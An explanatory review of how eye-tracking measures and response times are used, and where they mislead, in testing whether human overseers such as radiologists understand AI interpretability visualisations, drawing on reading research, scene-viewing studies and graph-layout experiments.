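# Eye Tracking and Response Times as Tests of Whether Overseers Understand AI Interpretability Visualisations

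## What overseers are shown and what eye trackers and clocks record

An interpretability visualisation is a picture meant to show why an AI system produced an output, or what happens inside the system when it does. Common forms are heatmaps laid over an image, bar charts of the factors behind a score, and graphs of a model's internal computation. Their readers include overseers, who are responsible for checking an AI system's output and can accept, reject or correct it. Whether an overseer has understood such a picture is hard to observe, and asking them is unreliable because people can feel that they follow an explanation when they do not. Some researchers therefore record where people look and how long they take to answer as evidence of understanding.

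When a radiologist opens a chest X-ray, AI software might add a verdict, such as "nodule, 78%", and a heatmap with a bright patch over the upper left lung. The radiologist has seconds to accept or reject the finding. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital through four months of ordinary work, two months with AI results displayed and two without. The middle half of the readings took between 6 and 24 seconds, and the mean was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. The AI results were on a second image, one scroll away from the X-ray. Shin and colleagues could not check whether a radiologist had looked at them in any particular case, which an eye tracker can record.

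Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4(c), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page in the version of 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts this among the Article's key requirements, but the Article itself specifies no test of whether a given display meets it. The duty does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.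 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices in the 2028 group. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most diagnostic imaging software belongs there because device law requires an outside body to assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. This may still change, as the Commission has proposed that medical devices be governed mainly by device law, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the European Parliament was due to vote on the device rules in December 2026.

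### The displays and how to read them

A saliency map is a heatmap or highlight that marks the parts of an input that influenced the model's output, according to an explanation method. One simple method covers each small patch of an image in turn, reruns the model and colours the patch by how far the score falls. To read the map, a person needs to know which output it refers to, because a patch that raised the score for "nodule" may not have affected the score for "fluid". They also need to know how the colours are scaled. Many programs stretch the scale to fit each image, so the reddest patch is the most influential one in that image but may still have had little effect on the score. A saliency map also doesn't show why a patch mattered. If a patch over a rib is highlighted, the model may have responded to the edge of the bone, its brightness or something behind it.

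Some marks on an image are not saliency maps. The software in the South Korean hospital drew a contour around a suspected lesion whenever its score reached 15%. Shin and colleagues describe the contour as a way of localising the lesion, and the pixels inside it need not be the ones that produced the score.

Feature-importance charts suit models whose inputs are a list of named quantities. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of returning to hospital at 30%, against an average of 20%. The chart might have a bar of +8 points for age, one of +6 for earlier admissions and one of −4 for normal blood pressure. In additive charts like this one, the bars sum to the gap between the patient's score and the average, here 10 points. A bar's direction shows whether the input raises or lowers the score, and its length shows by how much. Each bar describes how the model's score depends on an entry in the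 patient's record. A common mistake is to read the bars causally, for example by concluding from the +6 that avoiding one admission would lower the patient's risk by about that much. Saliency maps and feature-importance charts are both attribution displays, which assign shares of influence on an output to inputs or features.

An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of a model's internal features and their estimated influence on one another for a given output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to occur with some recognisable content, and researchers label it by that content. In an invented example, a language model has to complete the sentence "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the". The graph might have an arrow from the word "Kyoto" to a node labelled "Japan", and arrows from "Japan" and "currency" to the output "yen". The reader traces paths from the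 input words to the output and takes heavier lines as stronger influence. Reading such a graph takes more background knowledge than reading a heatmap. The labels are researchers' interpretations, researchers usually prune the weaker links so that the graph fits on a screen, and the graph applies to only one input.

### Reading the display, understanding the model, judging the case

"Understanding the picture" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them. Reading the display means knowing what its marks stand for, for example, that the bright patch is the region with the largest estimated influence on the nodule score. Understanding the model means drawing a correct conclusion about how it behaves, such as that it reacts to small round shadows anywhere and would therefore react to a nipple as well. Forward prediction tests, in which people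 predict the model's output on a new case, are meant to test this. Judging the case means knowing whether the model is right about this patient.

A person can read the display without difficulty and still misjudge the case. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, once with boxes around suspected nodules and once, at least two weeks later, without. The boxes were simulated AI output, and the radiologists believed that the AI had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Twelve of the X-rays showed no lesion, and on these a radiologist had deliberately placed the box over a harmless structure, such as a nipple shadow or overlapping ribs. One reader accepted 8 of these 12 false boxes, and judged 2 of the 12 X-rays correctly with the boxes and 7 without them. The other two readers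 each accepted one false box. Nobody asked the readers what a box meant, but boxes are so easy to read that misreading them is unlikely to have caused the errors.

Conversely, a radiologist who ignores the box and relies on anatomy may judge every case correctly and learn nothing about the model. The accuracy of the final decision, which hospitals care about most, is therefore a poor measure of whether the radiologist understood the display.

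Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it. Suppose a model has learned to score X-rays by a text marker that one hospital's portable machine prints in the corner, but a faulty explanation method colours the lung red. Suppose a better model responds to the lung itself and produces an identical map. Radiologists would read both maps with equal ease, and their eye movements and response times would differ only by chance, because they would be looking at the same picture. No measurement of the viewer can therefore expose the bad map. Someone has to experiment on the model, for example by covering the marker and checking whether the score changes.

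### From infrared light to fixations

Most modern eye trackers use a video camera and infrared light. Felßberg and Strazdas (2025) explain the principle in *RELAY*. Small lamps shine infrared light at the eye. The cornea, the clear front surface, reflects it as a bright spot, while the pupil usually appears to the camera as a dark disc. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the camera image and the bright spot stays almost still, so the offset between them changes with the direction of gaze. The tracker also uses the bright spot as a reference point to compensate in part for small head movements, but large ones still reduce accuracy.

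Before the tracker can turn the offset into a position on the screen, the person has to calibrate it by looking at a series of known points. Matsumoto and colleagues used 16 points before every session. Commercial trackers typically take 50 or 60 samples a second and locate the gaze to within half a degree of visual angle, according to *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, half a degree is about 5 millimetres on the screen.

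This 5-millimetre error limits what a study can measure. Researchers count fixations within areas of interest, which are regions they draw on the display, and each area has to be comfortably larger than the error. Matsumoto and colleagues added a margin of 50 pixels, about 12 millimetres, around each lesion. A bright patch on a lung is large enough for this method, but the labels of a dense attribution graph may be only a few millimetres apart. Enlarging the graph to separate them would change the display being tested.

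What the tracker delivers is a long list of screen positions with times. Software then sorts the samples into fixations, periods in which the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025), in *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*, review the rules for doing so. A velocity rule computes the speed of the gaze from one sample to the next. At 60 samples a second, a shift of 0.1 degrees between samples amounts to 6 degrees a second, and a shift of 3 degrees amounts to 180. With a threshold of, say, 30 degrees a second, the small shift counts as part of a fixation and the large one as part of a saccade. A dispersion rule takes a short window of samples and adds the horizontal spread of the gaze to the vertical spread:

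D = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

If D stays below a threshold, the window counts as a fixation.

Typical fixations last 200 to 300 milliseconds, or 12 to 18 samples at this rate. *An Empirical Eye-Tracking Study of Feature Model Comprehension* (Rezaei Sepasi, Nezami Balouchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a wider range of 100 to 400 milliseconds. Saccades last 30 to 70 milliseconds, or only two to four samples. Researchers don't agree on the right thresholds, and the choice affects the result. Laborde and colleagues report that on still images the velocity rule typically agrees with human coders at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The dispersion rule rarely gets above 0.45.

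### The standard measures, worked through on one record

Suppose the radiologist from the opening example sees three areas of interest side by side: the verdict, the heatmap and the plain scan. The display appears at time zero, and the radiologist presses "reject" after 3,200 milliseconds. The invented record below has eight fixations, with a 50-millisecond saccade between consecutive fixations. After the last fixation, the radiologist looks down at the keyboard.

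| Fixation | Area of interest | Start (ms) | End (ms) | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verdict | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | Heatmap | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 3 | Heatmap | 650 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 4 | Scan | 1,050 | 1,450 | 400 |
| 5 | Heatmap | 1,500 | 1,700 | 200 |
| 6 | Scan | 1,750 | 2,250 | 500 |
| 7 | Scan | 2,300 | 2,600 | 300 |
| 8 | Verdict | 2,650 | 2,850 | 200 |

The fixation count is 8 for the whole display: 2 on the verdict, 3 on the heatmap and 3 on the scan. The durations add up to 2,500 milliseconds, so the mean fixation duration is 2,500 / 8 = 312.5 milliseconds.

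Dwell time is the summed duration of all fixations within an area of interest. It is 300 + 350 + 200 = 850 milliseconds for the heatmap, 1,200 for the scan and 450 for the verdict. Definitions vary between studies, so they need to be checked before figures are compared. Laborde and colleagues call the summed duration "total dwell time" and use "dwell time" for a single visit to the area, which would give the heatmap two dwell times, of 650 and 200 milliseconds. Matsumoto and colleagues counted all the time the gaze spent inside the area.

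A gaze transition is a move from one area of interest to another. The record contains five: verdict to heatmap, heatmap to scan, scan to heatmap, heatmap to scan, and scan to verdict. Three are between the heatmap and the scan. The jumps from fixation 2 to 3 and from 6 to 7 stay within one area, so they are not transitions.

Response time, from the appearance of the display to the answer, is 3.2 seconds. Measuring it requires only a clock, which makes it by far the cheapest of these measures. Reading times in hospital logs include more, though. Those of Shin and colleagues ran from the opening of an X-ray to its transcription, so they included any time spent looking at the patient's records or earlier images.

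The measures are not equally robust to errors in detecting fixations. If the software misses the small saccade between fixations 6 and 7, it merges them into a single fixation of 850 milliseconds. The fixation count then drops to 7 and the mean duration rises from 312.5 to about 364 milliseconds, an increase of 17%, although the eye movements are the same. Dwell time on the scan rises by only 4%, from 1,200 to 1,250 milliseconds, and the transitions and response time do not change.

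Even a perfect record of this kind shows only where a person looked. It can identify a radiologist who never looks at the diseased area, but *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* also describes errors in which the radiologist looks at the right area and fails to recognise the disease. Interpretability displays raise the same difficulty, because the three moves between heatmap and scan could come from a radiologist checking the bright patch against the anatomy or from one who cannot work out how the two pictures correspond.

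## How fixations and response times are supposed to reveal understanding

Researchers need a theory to infer what people understood from where they looked. The usual one comes from research on reading. In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published an analysis of the eye movements of 14 students reading short scientific texts, which relied on two assumptions. The immediacy assumption is that readers process each word as far as they can as soon as they reach it. The eye-mind assumption is that readers keep looking at a word for as long as they are processing it. If both are true, the time spent looking at a word equals the time needed to process it, and a long pause marks a place where the reader had more processing to do.

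*Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982) illustrates immediacy with the sentence "The old train the young". By the third word, people have already chosen a meaning for "old" and "train". Most will have taken "train" for a noun and have to revise when they read on.

To test the theory, Just and Carpenter measured the gaze duration of every word, which is the total time the eye spends on it before moving on, and averaged it over the readers. They then estimated how much each property of a word added. Each extra syllable added 52 milliseconds, so readers should look at a three-syllable word for 104 milliseconds longer than at an equally common one-syllable word. Rare words and words at the ends of sentences also took longer. Together, such properties accounted for 72% of the variation in average gaze duration. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) call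 this figure impressive in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, but go on to criticise the analysis in detail.

AI researchers have since adopted these assumptions. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) start from them in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, which compares where 23 people looked in film plot summaries with the words that question-answering models weighted most heavily.

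### Problems that arise even with text

Long words tend to be rare, so the effects of length and rarity are hard to separate. Kliegl and colleagues recorded six people reading the opening of Camus's novel *The Plague*. The number of syllables explained 32% of the variation in gaze duration when it entered the regression first, but only 5% when it entered after word frequency. The estimate of 52 milliseconds per syllable therefore depends heavily on which other variables the researcher includes.

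Their other objection matters more for pictures. Kliegl wrote a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, with no comprehension involved, and long words still had longer gaze durations because they were bigger targets. Averaging over more simulated readers strengthened this spurious correlation between word length and gaze duration, from 0.47 with two readers to 0.77 with eight. A nonzero effect therefore proves little about comprehension, since semi-random fixations would produce one too.

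Dwell time on an area of interest depends partly on the area's size. If a heatmap fills 40% of the screen and the verdict 5%, a randomly wandering gaze will spend eight times as long on the heatmap as on the verdict. Researchers have to allow for this before they attribute a difference in dwell time to understanding. It is also harder to assess a particular overseer than a group, because Just and Carpenter's model fitted individual readers much less well than it fitted the average across readers.

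Neither assumption is exactly right. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, explains that readers pick up some information about a word before they look at it, and that some of the processing spills over into the next fixation. Readers look at only about a quarter of words with two or three letters, although they evidently take in many of the rest. Just and colleagues found very little spillover in their own data, where the length and frequency of the previous word explained 0.4% of the variation in gaze duration, compared with 23.8% for those of the current word. Rayner thinks spillover is real but still regards fixation times as a reasonable estimate of how long each word takes to process.

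*The conception of comprehension in two eye movement tracking models* (Soliman, 2019) points out that readers can process a word without understanding it. When Just and colleagues had students press a button to bring up each word, the students spent an extra 1.4 seconds on an unfamiliar term such as "thermoluminescence". The delay is good evidence that they were working on the word, but no evidence that they worked out what it meant. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) reports that fixation duration distinguished highly skilled from less skilled university readers. But the researchers had measured that skill beforehand with separate tests, so the result concerns how well people read in general, not whether they understood the sentence in front of them.

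### Why pictures are a weaker case

Text suits this kind of analysis unusually well because it comes in separate units with a fixed order, and researchers can use how common each word is to predict which ones should take longer. Sharp vision covers only about 2 degrees, or some six characters in the set-up of Kliegl and colleagues, so readers have to look at most long words directly. A chest X-ray with a heatmap has no such units or order, and researchers have no equivalent of word frequency to predict how hard a bright patch over the left lung is to process. Viewers also take in more from around the point of fixation in a picture than in text. Contrast and colour attract the eye regardless of comprehension, which is a particular problem with heatmaps because their designers use strong colours to draw attention.

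Rayner calls it "somewhat hazardous" to generalise between reading, viewing scenes and visual search. People who make long fixations when reading don't necessarily make long ones in the other two tasks. Typical averages also differ, at 225 to 250 milliseconds in silent reading, 260 to 330 in viewing scenes and 180 to 275 in visual search. An average of 270 milliseconds would be long for a reader but ordinary for someone looking at a photograph. An overseer with an annotated X-ray reads, views a scene and searches for a target within a few seconds.

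Experiments that hide the picture or text partway through each fixation suggest that people use fixation time differently when viewing scenes than when reading. According to *Eye Movements and Visual Encoding During Scene Perception*, viewers need to see a scene for at least 150 milliseconds of every fixation to process it normally, whereas readers need to see the words for only 50 to 60. In other experiments that Rayner reviews, the scene appeared only after the eye had landed. Some fixations lengthened to make up for the delay, but others lasted about as long as usual. The share of fixations that responded to what was on the screen was much smaller for scenes than for text, so more of the fixation times recorded for pictures reflect a timer that runs regardless of what the person is thinking.

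### What long fixations on scenes reflect

*Why we linger*, the preprint of a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study, directly examines the eye-mind assumption for pictures. Five people viewed 4,080 photographs of natural scenes in a captioning task. The researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active nerve cells millisecond by millisecond.

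Fixations were longer on parts of the photographs that artificial neural networks predicted to be memorable and that were likely to figure in a caption. Longer fixations also coincided with a tighter coupling between slow and fast brain rhythms, especially in frontal regions and in the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories. They fell on the simpler parts of the photographs, as estimated by the networks, whereas harder visual processing should have produced longer fixations on the more complicated parts. The timing of activity in the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, did not explain why some fixations lasted longer either. The study's conclusion is that people linger to store what they have seen.

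A defender of the eye-mind assumption could accept all this, since storing something in memory is also mental work on the thing being looked at. But the result undermines the inference, made in many applied studies, that a part was difficult because the fixation on it was long.

Earlier evidence suggests the opposite about both the brain and the behaviour. For *Neural Correlates of Fixation Duration during Real-world Scene Viewing* (2015), Henderson and Choi scanned 31 people who were memorising 22 scenes. Activity in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex rose with fixation duration, while activity in the right hippocampus fell. This study measured blood flow and the later one measured the coordination of rhythms, so the hippocampal findings may be compatible, but the hippocampus's role remains unsettled. Henderson and Choi also review experiments in which researchers dimmed or blurred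 a scene while the eye was moving, so that the next fixation landed on a worse image. The worse the image, the longer that fixation lasted. Visual difficulty can therefore lengthen a fixation, even if it isn't the main reason fixations on clear photographs vary in length.

It is unclear how much of this applies to diagrams. People recognise a photographed dog at a glance, so difficulty can have little effect on how long they fixate on it. An attribution graph has labels to read, arrows to trace and line widths to compare, so difficulty may well be the main influence on fixation durations, as it seems to be in text. The captioning task also rewarded people for remembering things, whereas an overseer has to accept or reject an output. But overseers need memory too. A radiologist comparing a heatmap with the plain scan beside it has to remember the position of the bright patch while looking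 across, so a long fixation on the patch might come from someone using the display as its designers intended. The study also had only five participants, too few to show much about how people differ. *Working memory control predicts fixation duration in scene-viewing* (Loh, Hall and colleagues, 2022) found among 98 people that fixation durations varied with the task and with how well a person could update the contents of working memory.

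### The same measure can point in opposite directions

It is unclear whether fixations should get longer or shorter when a display makes an overseer's job harder. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, Singh, Chanel and Roy (2021) had 14 volunteers fly a simulated aircraft on search-and-rescue missions while working with three drones. On the harder missions, the volunteers had to remember radio channels for two drones at a time instead of one, and steer close to restricted zones. They reacted more slowly and made more fixations, but their average fixation was shorter. Earlier work cited in the paper had reported that fixations lengthen with workload.

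A likely explanation is that these missions were hard because there was more to watch. The volunteers spent the extra time looking at the main flight screen and the map of restricted zones, and someone who has to watch two places can't look at either for long. The effect may reverse when people look at a single dense object. *Digital sketch maps and eye tracking statistics as instruments to obtain insights*, a study of how people look at maps, found longer average fixations on most settlements than on a road, and attributed this to settlements being more elaborate and so imposing more cognitive load. By that reasoning, the shorter fixations in the hard drone missions would suggest that those missions were easy.

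Singh and colleagues also tried to classify six-second stretches of data as coming from hard or easy missions. Measures of heart activity allowed up to 75% accuracy. Eye measures alone did no better than chance with any of the seven classification methods, even though their average differences between hard and easy missions were statistically significant. A measure can therefore differ between conditions across a group without showing what state a person is in at a given moment.

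Fixation durations can change within a single trial. In an experiment with 17 people, *Can natural scenes cue attention to multiple locations?* reports an average of 204 milliseconds for fixations while searching a scene and 296 milliseconds for fixations while responding. If one display requires more searching than another, the average fixation on it will be shorter even if viewers understand both equally well.

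Familiarity can also affect how long people fixate, which matters because overseers see the same kind of display every day. Nahari, Eldar and Pertzov (2024), in *Fixation durations on familiar items are longer due to attenuation of exploration*, showed people a familiar face either alone or among unfamiliar ones. Fixations on the familiar face were longer only when it was alone. This suggests that people stayed on it because there was nothing new to explore, rather than because retrieving a memory takes effort, as earlier researchers had proposed. *Eye Movement Correlates of Expertise in Visual Arts* likewise found longer fixations on paintings that viewers already knew. Fixations were also longer, on average, when viewers were less likely to prefer an original to an altered copy. Together, these two effects explained only about 1% of the variation. *Attention as foraging for information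 and value* reports the reverse for items within a display, where a second look at an item was shorter than a first look at a new one.

A radiologist who has seen hundreds of heatmaps could make longer or shorter fixations on the next one, depending on what else is on the screen. If fixation durations change over weeks of use, researchers would need other evidence before attributing the change to learning.

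### Looking without seeing

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 2013) shows that people can look at something large without noticing it. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung CT images for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

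An analysis of dwell time would have credited those 12 with inspecting the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five such studies in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large mass in the breast. The objection that good radiologists ought to ignore a gorilla, because it is irrelevant to the search for nodules, would not apply to those objects. Robson and Tangen (2023) make an argument similar to that objection in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version of it, which they attribute to the analysts' skill in filtering out irrelevant information.

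The filtering that Robson and Tangen describe is a problem for tests of AI displays because overseers are experts too. A radiologist searching for nodules may look at the heatmap's bright patch and notice only the lung tissue underneath it, not what the colour indicates about the model. The eye tracker would still record a fixation on the explanation.

The absence of a fixation is more informative. Someone who never looked near a small label in an attribution graph almost certainly didn't read it, though a viewer can notice a large red area without looking directly at it.

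### A response time is a sum

Between the appearance of a display and the press of a button, an overseer has to find the relevant part, read it, reason about it, decide and respond. In the simplest account these stages follow one another, and the response time T is their sum:

T = t_search + t_read + t_reason + t_decide + t_respond

Response time measures only the total, T. Two hypothetical radiologists each take 3.2 seconds to reject a finding. Both spend 0.6 seconds reading, 0.3 deciding and 0.4 responding. The first spends 1.4 seconds looking for the heatmap's colour key and 0.5 reasoning about the patch, while the second finds the key in 0.3 seconds and reasons for 1.6. The designer ought to move the colour key for the first and perhaps leave the display alone for the second, but response times alone don't reveal this difference. Real stages probably also overlap, because people begin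 to reason before they have finished reading, in which case the formula is only an approximation.

Short response times are also ambiguous, because a quick answer may come from someone who grasped the display at once or from someone who ignored it. Response times therefore mean little without a record of whether the answers were right. The diffusion model, a statistical model of decisions, uses speed and accuracy together to separate some of their components.

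An eye tracker helps divide the total response time into stages. The time before the first fixation on the colour key is a rough estimate of search time. In the earlier record of eight fixations, the last fixation ended at 2,850 milliseconds and the button press came at 3,200, leaving at most 350 milliseconds after the last look at the screen. Reading and reasoning are harder to separate because both happen while the eye rests on the same spot. Experimenters can also mask parts of the display to separate search from reasoning.

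Having to respond can also change the behaviour under study. Just and colleagues compared eye-tracking data with three versions of a task in which students pressed a button to see each new word of the same texts. Reading took about 462 milliseconds a word with button pressing and 239 with eye tracking. Part of the gap arose because the eye-tracking average counted skipped words as zero; readers spent 327 milliseconds on the words they did look at. The version that hid each word when the next one appeared gave results fairly similar to the eye-tracking data. In the version that left earlier words on the screen, some students pressed the button three or four times in quick succession and then read the whole group, so the time logged for each word no longer measured how long they spent reading it.

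### Comparing matched displays

People who use these measures can answer much of this by comparing two displays that carry the same information and differ in one respect. They then don't need to know what a 300-millisecond fixation means or how long each stage takes. Suppose people answer the same question from two versions of an attribution graph, with the same nodes and labels in the same places, but the arrows cross in only one version. If the average answer takes 9.4 seconds with crossings and 8.1 without, the time for reading the labels and pressing the button should be about the same in both and cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. The remaining 1.3 seconds are a comprehension cost, meaning the extra time, eye movements or errors that one display causes compared with another carrying the same information. Having each person use both versions, with different but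 equally hard questions, also removes stable differences between people.

The experiments with dimmed and blurred scenes show that the method can work for pictures. Only the quality of the image changed, while the content and the task stayed the same, so the longer fixations can be attributed to image quality. Henderson and Choi report that fixations also became shorter when a blurred scene sharpened partway through. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a correlation between fixation duration and how complicated a region looks.

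The two versions must differ only in whether the arrows cross. If uncrossing the arrows also moves the labels, search changes along with tracing, and either could account for the 1.3 seconds. Areas of interest must be the same size in both versions, or the larger will collect more fixations by chance. People may also read a cleaner graph less carefully because it looks easy, and so answer faster but make more mistakes. Researchers can score the answers to check whether the time saved reflects this rather than better understanding.

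Subtraction measures a difference between displays, usually averaged over many people, so it cannot show that a particular person understood either one. A radiologist who is 1.3 seconds faster with the better graph may have misunderstood both. Many of the displays that a hospital would want to compare are also hard to match. A heatmap and a bar chart of risk factors contain different information about the model, so people who take longer over one may simply have more to learn from it.

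## Controlled experiments on diagrams

Graph-drawing researchers have compared different drawings of the same graph since the 1990s. A graph here is a set of nodes joined by links, such as a family tree or an attribution graph. Moving the nodes changes how the graph looks but not which nodes are connected, so experimenters can set the same task for each drawing and compare response times, errors and sometimes gaze. Participants are usually asked to find the shortest path between two nodes (the route with the fewest links) and give its length. This task has a definite right answer, but questions about why a model produced an output often don't.

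The computer scientist Helen Purchase ran some of the first of these experiments. In 1997, Purchase compared five layout rules and found that avoiding crossed lines mattered far more than the other four, which included symmetry. Response times and errors don't show how crossings slow people down, so Huang (2011) used eye tracking to study this in *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior*.

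Huang began with 12 people and small graphs of at most 11 nodes. People took 1.58 seconds longer to find paths in drawings with crossings on the path than in drawings without (9.36 seconds against 7.78). Their eyes passed smoothly through the crossings. They spent the extra time on dead-end links that pointed towards the target, which happened to be more common in the drawings with crossings. One drawing with eight crossings on the path took 0.87 seconds less than its crossing-free partner, though this difference was not significant. In that pair, most people started from the node at the top or left, which had one link in the crossed drawing and four in the other. From the times alone, Huang would have blamed the crossings for delays that came mostly from other features of the layout.

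### Crossings that cost time but not accuracy

*An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* (Huang, 2008) gives the fullest description of the next experiment, in which 16 people worked with larger graphs. One graph had 32 nodes and 43 links, in two parts. Huang drew it three times, keeping the layout of the first part, which contained the only path between nodes 1 and 2, and rearranging the second. In one drawing no lines crossed the path, in another lines crossed it at nearly 90 degrees, and in the third they crossed it at small angles. Huang also changed the labels each time so that nobody would recognise the graph.

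In each drawing, everyone looked for the path twice, once with its end nodes highlighted and once without, and also looked for the node with the most links. Huang told them to be as quick as they could without giving up accuracy. The table gives median times and error rates.

| Lines crossing the path | Path, ends highlighted | Path, ends not highlighted | Most connected node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.81 s, 0% | 9.54 s, 0% | 16.37 s, 0% |
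| At nearly 90 degrees | 14.74 s, 0% | 16.28 s, 0% | 19.97 s, 6.25% |
| At small angles | 29.41 s, 0% | 33.58 s, 0% | 23.22 s, 25% |

When the ends were highlighted, near-right-angle crossings added about 8 seconds to the median response time, and small-angle crossings added another 15. All pairwise differences between the drawings were significant. Judged by accuracy alone, the three drawings would have seemed equally good.

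Accuracy was unlikely to differ, though, because there was only one path to find and no deadline, so anyone who kept looking would find it. If Huang had stopped everyone after ten seconds, the effect would probably have appeared as errors instead.

It is less clear that the angle caused the extra 15 seconds, because the small-angle drawing also had more crossings. People made more errors finding the most connected node in the crossed drawings, but Huang attributes this to links bunched so tightly around the nodes that they were hard to count.

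### A fast drawing that people got wrong

Huang also drew a graph of 20 nodes and 32 links in three ways. Here several routes joined the two end nodes, so people could choose the wrong one. With the end nodes highlighted, a drawing with 12 crossings in total took a median of 13.33 seconds, and 5 of the 16 people (31.25%) got it wrong. A drawing with 37 crossings took 16.07 seconds, and nobody got it wrong. Someone choosing between these two drawings by response time would have picked the one that led to more errors.

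Neither difference is strong evidence by itself. The times did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Huang reports no test for the errors, and an exact paired test on five errors against none gives p = 0.06. The task without highlighting provides some further evidence, because the drawing with 12 crossings again produced more errors (37.5% against 12.5%) and this time also took participants significantly longer (21.91 seconds against 15.12).

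One possible reason is that the medians include wrong answers. A person who mistakes a longer route for the shortest one can stop searching early, so the error looks like efficiency. The same could happen with an overseer who traces the first plausible route through an attribution graph and presses "accept".

### What watching gaze videos can show

Huang's tracker recorded a video of the screen with a cursor marking the gaze. When the path had no crossings, the cursor moved quickly and smoothly. At near-right-angle crossings it slowed but stayed smooth. At small-angle crossings it became very slow and went back and forth around the crossing points, especially on one link. Seven people watched their own videos and explained what they had been doing. One said that with a small angle "you have to be careful" to end up at the right node.

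Huang chose video because fixation counts and average durations are hard to connect to particular nodes and lines. This is partly because lines can be closer together than the tracking error. People sat about 40 centimetres from the screen, where an error of half a degree is about 3.5 millimetres. Two lines crossing at 10 degrees stay within 3.5 millimetres of each other for about 2 centimetres on either side of the crossing. Software would often be unable to tell which line a person was following near such a crossing, which is where people got confused.

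Using video also has drawbacks. Huang does not count the back-and-forth movements, so their share of the 15-second difference is unknown. Anyone watching the videos can also see which drawing is on the screen and may expect trouble at the small angles. Huang mentions no second observer who could have checked the judgements. The videos are convincing evidence that people hesitated at the crossings, but they provide no measure that another laboratory could apply to a new display. Huang called the findings "far from conclusive" and planned to add standard eye-movement measures.

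Chen, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Strategies for Graph Visualizations that Wrap Around in Torus Topology*, counted back-and-forth eye movements as people read drawings in which a link can leave the picture at one edge and re-enter at the opposite edge. They defined a glance as a jump of the gaze followed by a return jump that ends less than a third of its own length from the starting point. People made more glances, and more gaze transitions between areas of interest, when the drawing stopped at its edges than when strips of it were repeated around the outside to show where the links continued.

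These counts also have weaknesses that video does not remove. Chen and colleagues discarded 6 of their 19 recordings because the tracker lost track of participants' eyes too often. The versions with repeated parts were also larger, up to nine times the area of the plain one, and size alone affects where people look. Their comparison of gaze transitions used only one representative graph.

### The pull of lines that head towards the target

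The videos also showed a habit that Huang calls the geodesic-path tendency. People searching for a route prefer links that run close to the straight line between where they are and where they want to go. In one drawing of the 20-node graph, the shortest path made a wide detour through an uncluttered area, where it should have been easy to spot. But 15 of the 16 people first tried a longer route close to the straight line, and some never found the shortest one. One of them commented, "I often found the shortest route last."

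*Developing aesthetics for graph drawing based on eye tracking* (Huang, 2015) summarises the follow-up experiments. When two separate paths joined the end nodes, people took the one nearer to the straight line between those nodes 75% of the time. In another experiment, Huang drew each graph once with its dead ends pointing towards the target and once with them pointing away. Dead ends pointing towards the target significantly affected both response times and errors. Because Huang deliberately changed the direction of the dead ends, this result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a video.

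For gaze measures, the tendency means that early fixations on the wrong route are a poor sign of misunderstanding, because nearly everyone makes them, including people who understand the graph. Whether a person leaves the wrong route before answering is more informative. A single dwell time for the whole trial can't show this because it does not record the order of the fixations.

### Which crossings matter

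*Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* later tested crossing angles more directly. In one experiment, 22 people had to work out the length of a path that parallel lines crossed at different angles, and they did better with larger angles. Another 37 people then searched for shortest paths in ordinary graphs, where crossing angles vary. Of four ways to summarise the angles, the smallest angle on the path best predicted performance. It was more useful than the average angle, which makes sense if one confusing crossing is enough to send a reader down the wrong line.

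Huang's summary adds that crossings of 70 degrees or more were equivalent to none. Equivalence is a stronger claim than the absence of a significant difference, which can result from a small sample. An equivalence test must show that the data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. Huang's claim fits poorly with the 16-person experiment, where near-right-angle crossings doubled the median time. Huang suggested that the effects of single crossings build up in bigger graphs and along longer paths, and the path in that experiment had a length of six. The crossed drawings also had more tightly bunched links, which may have mattered too.

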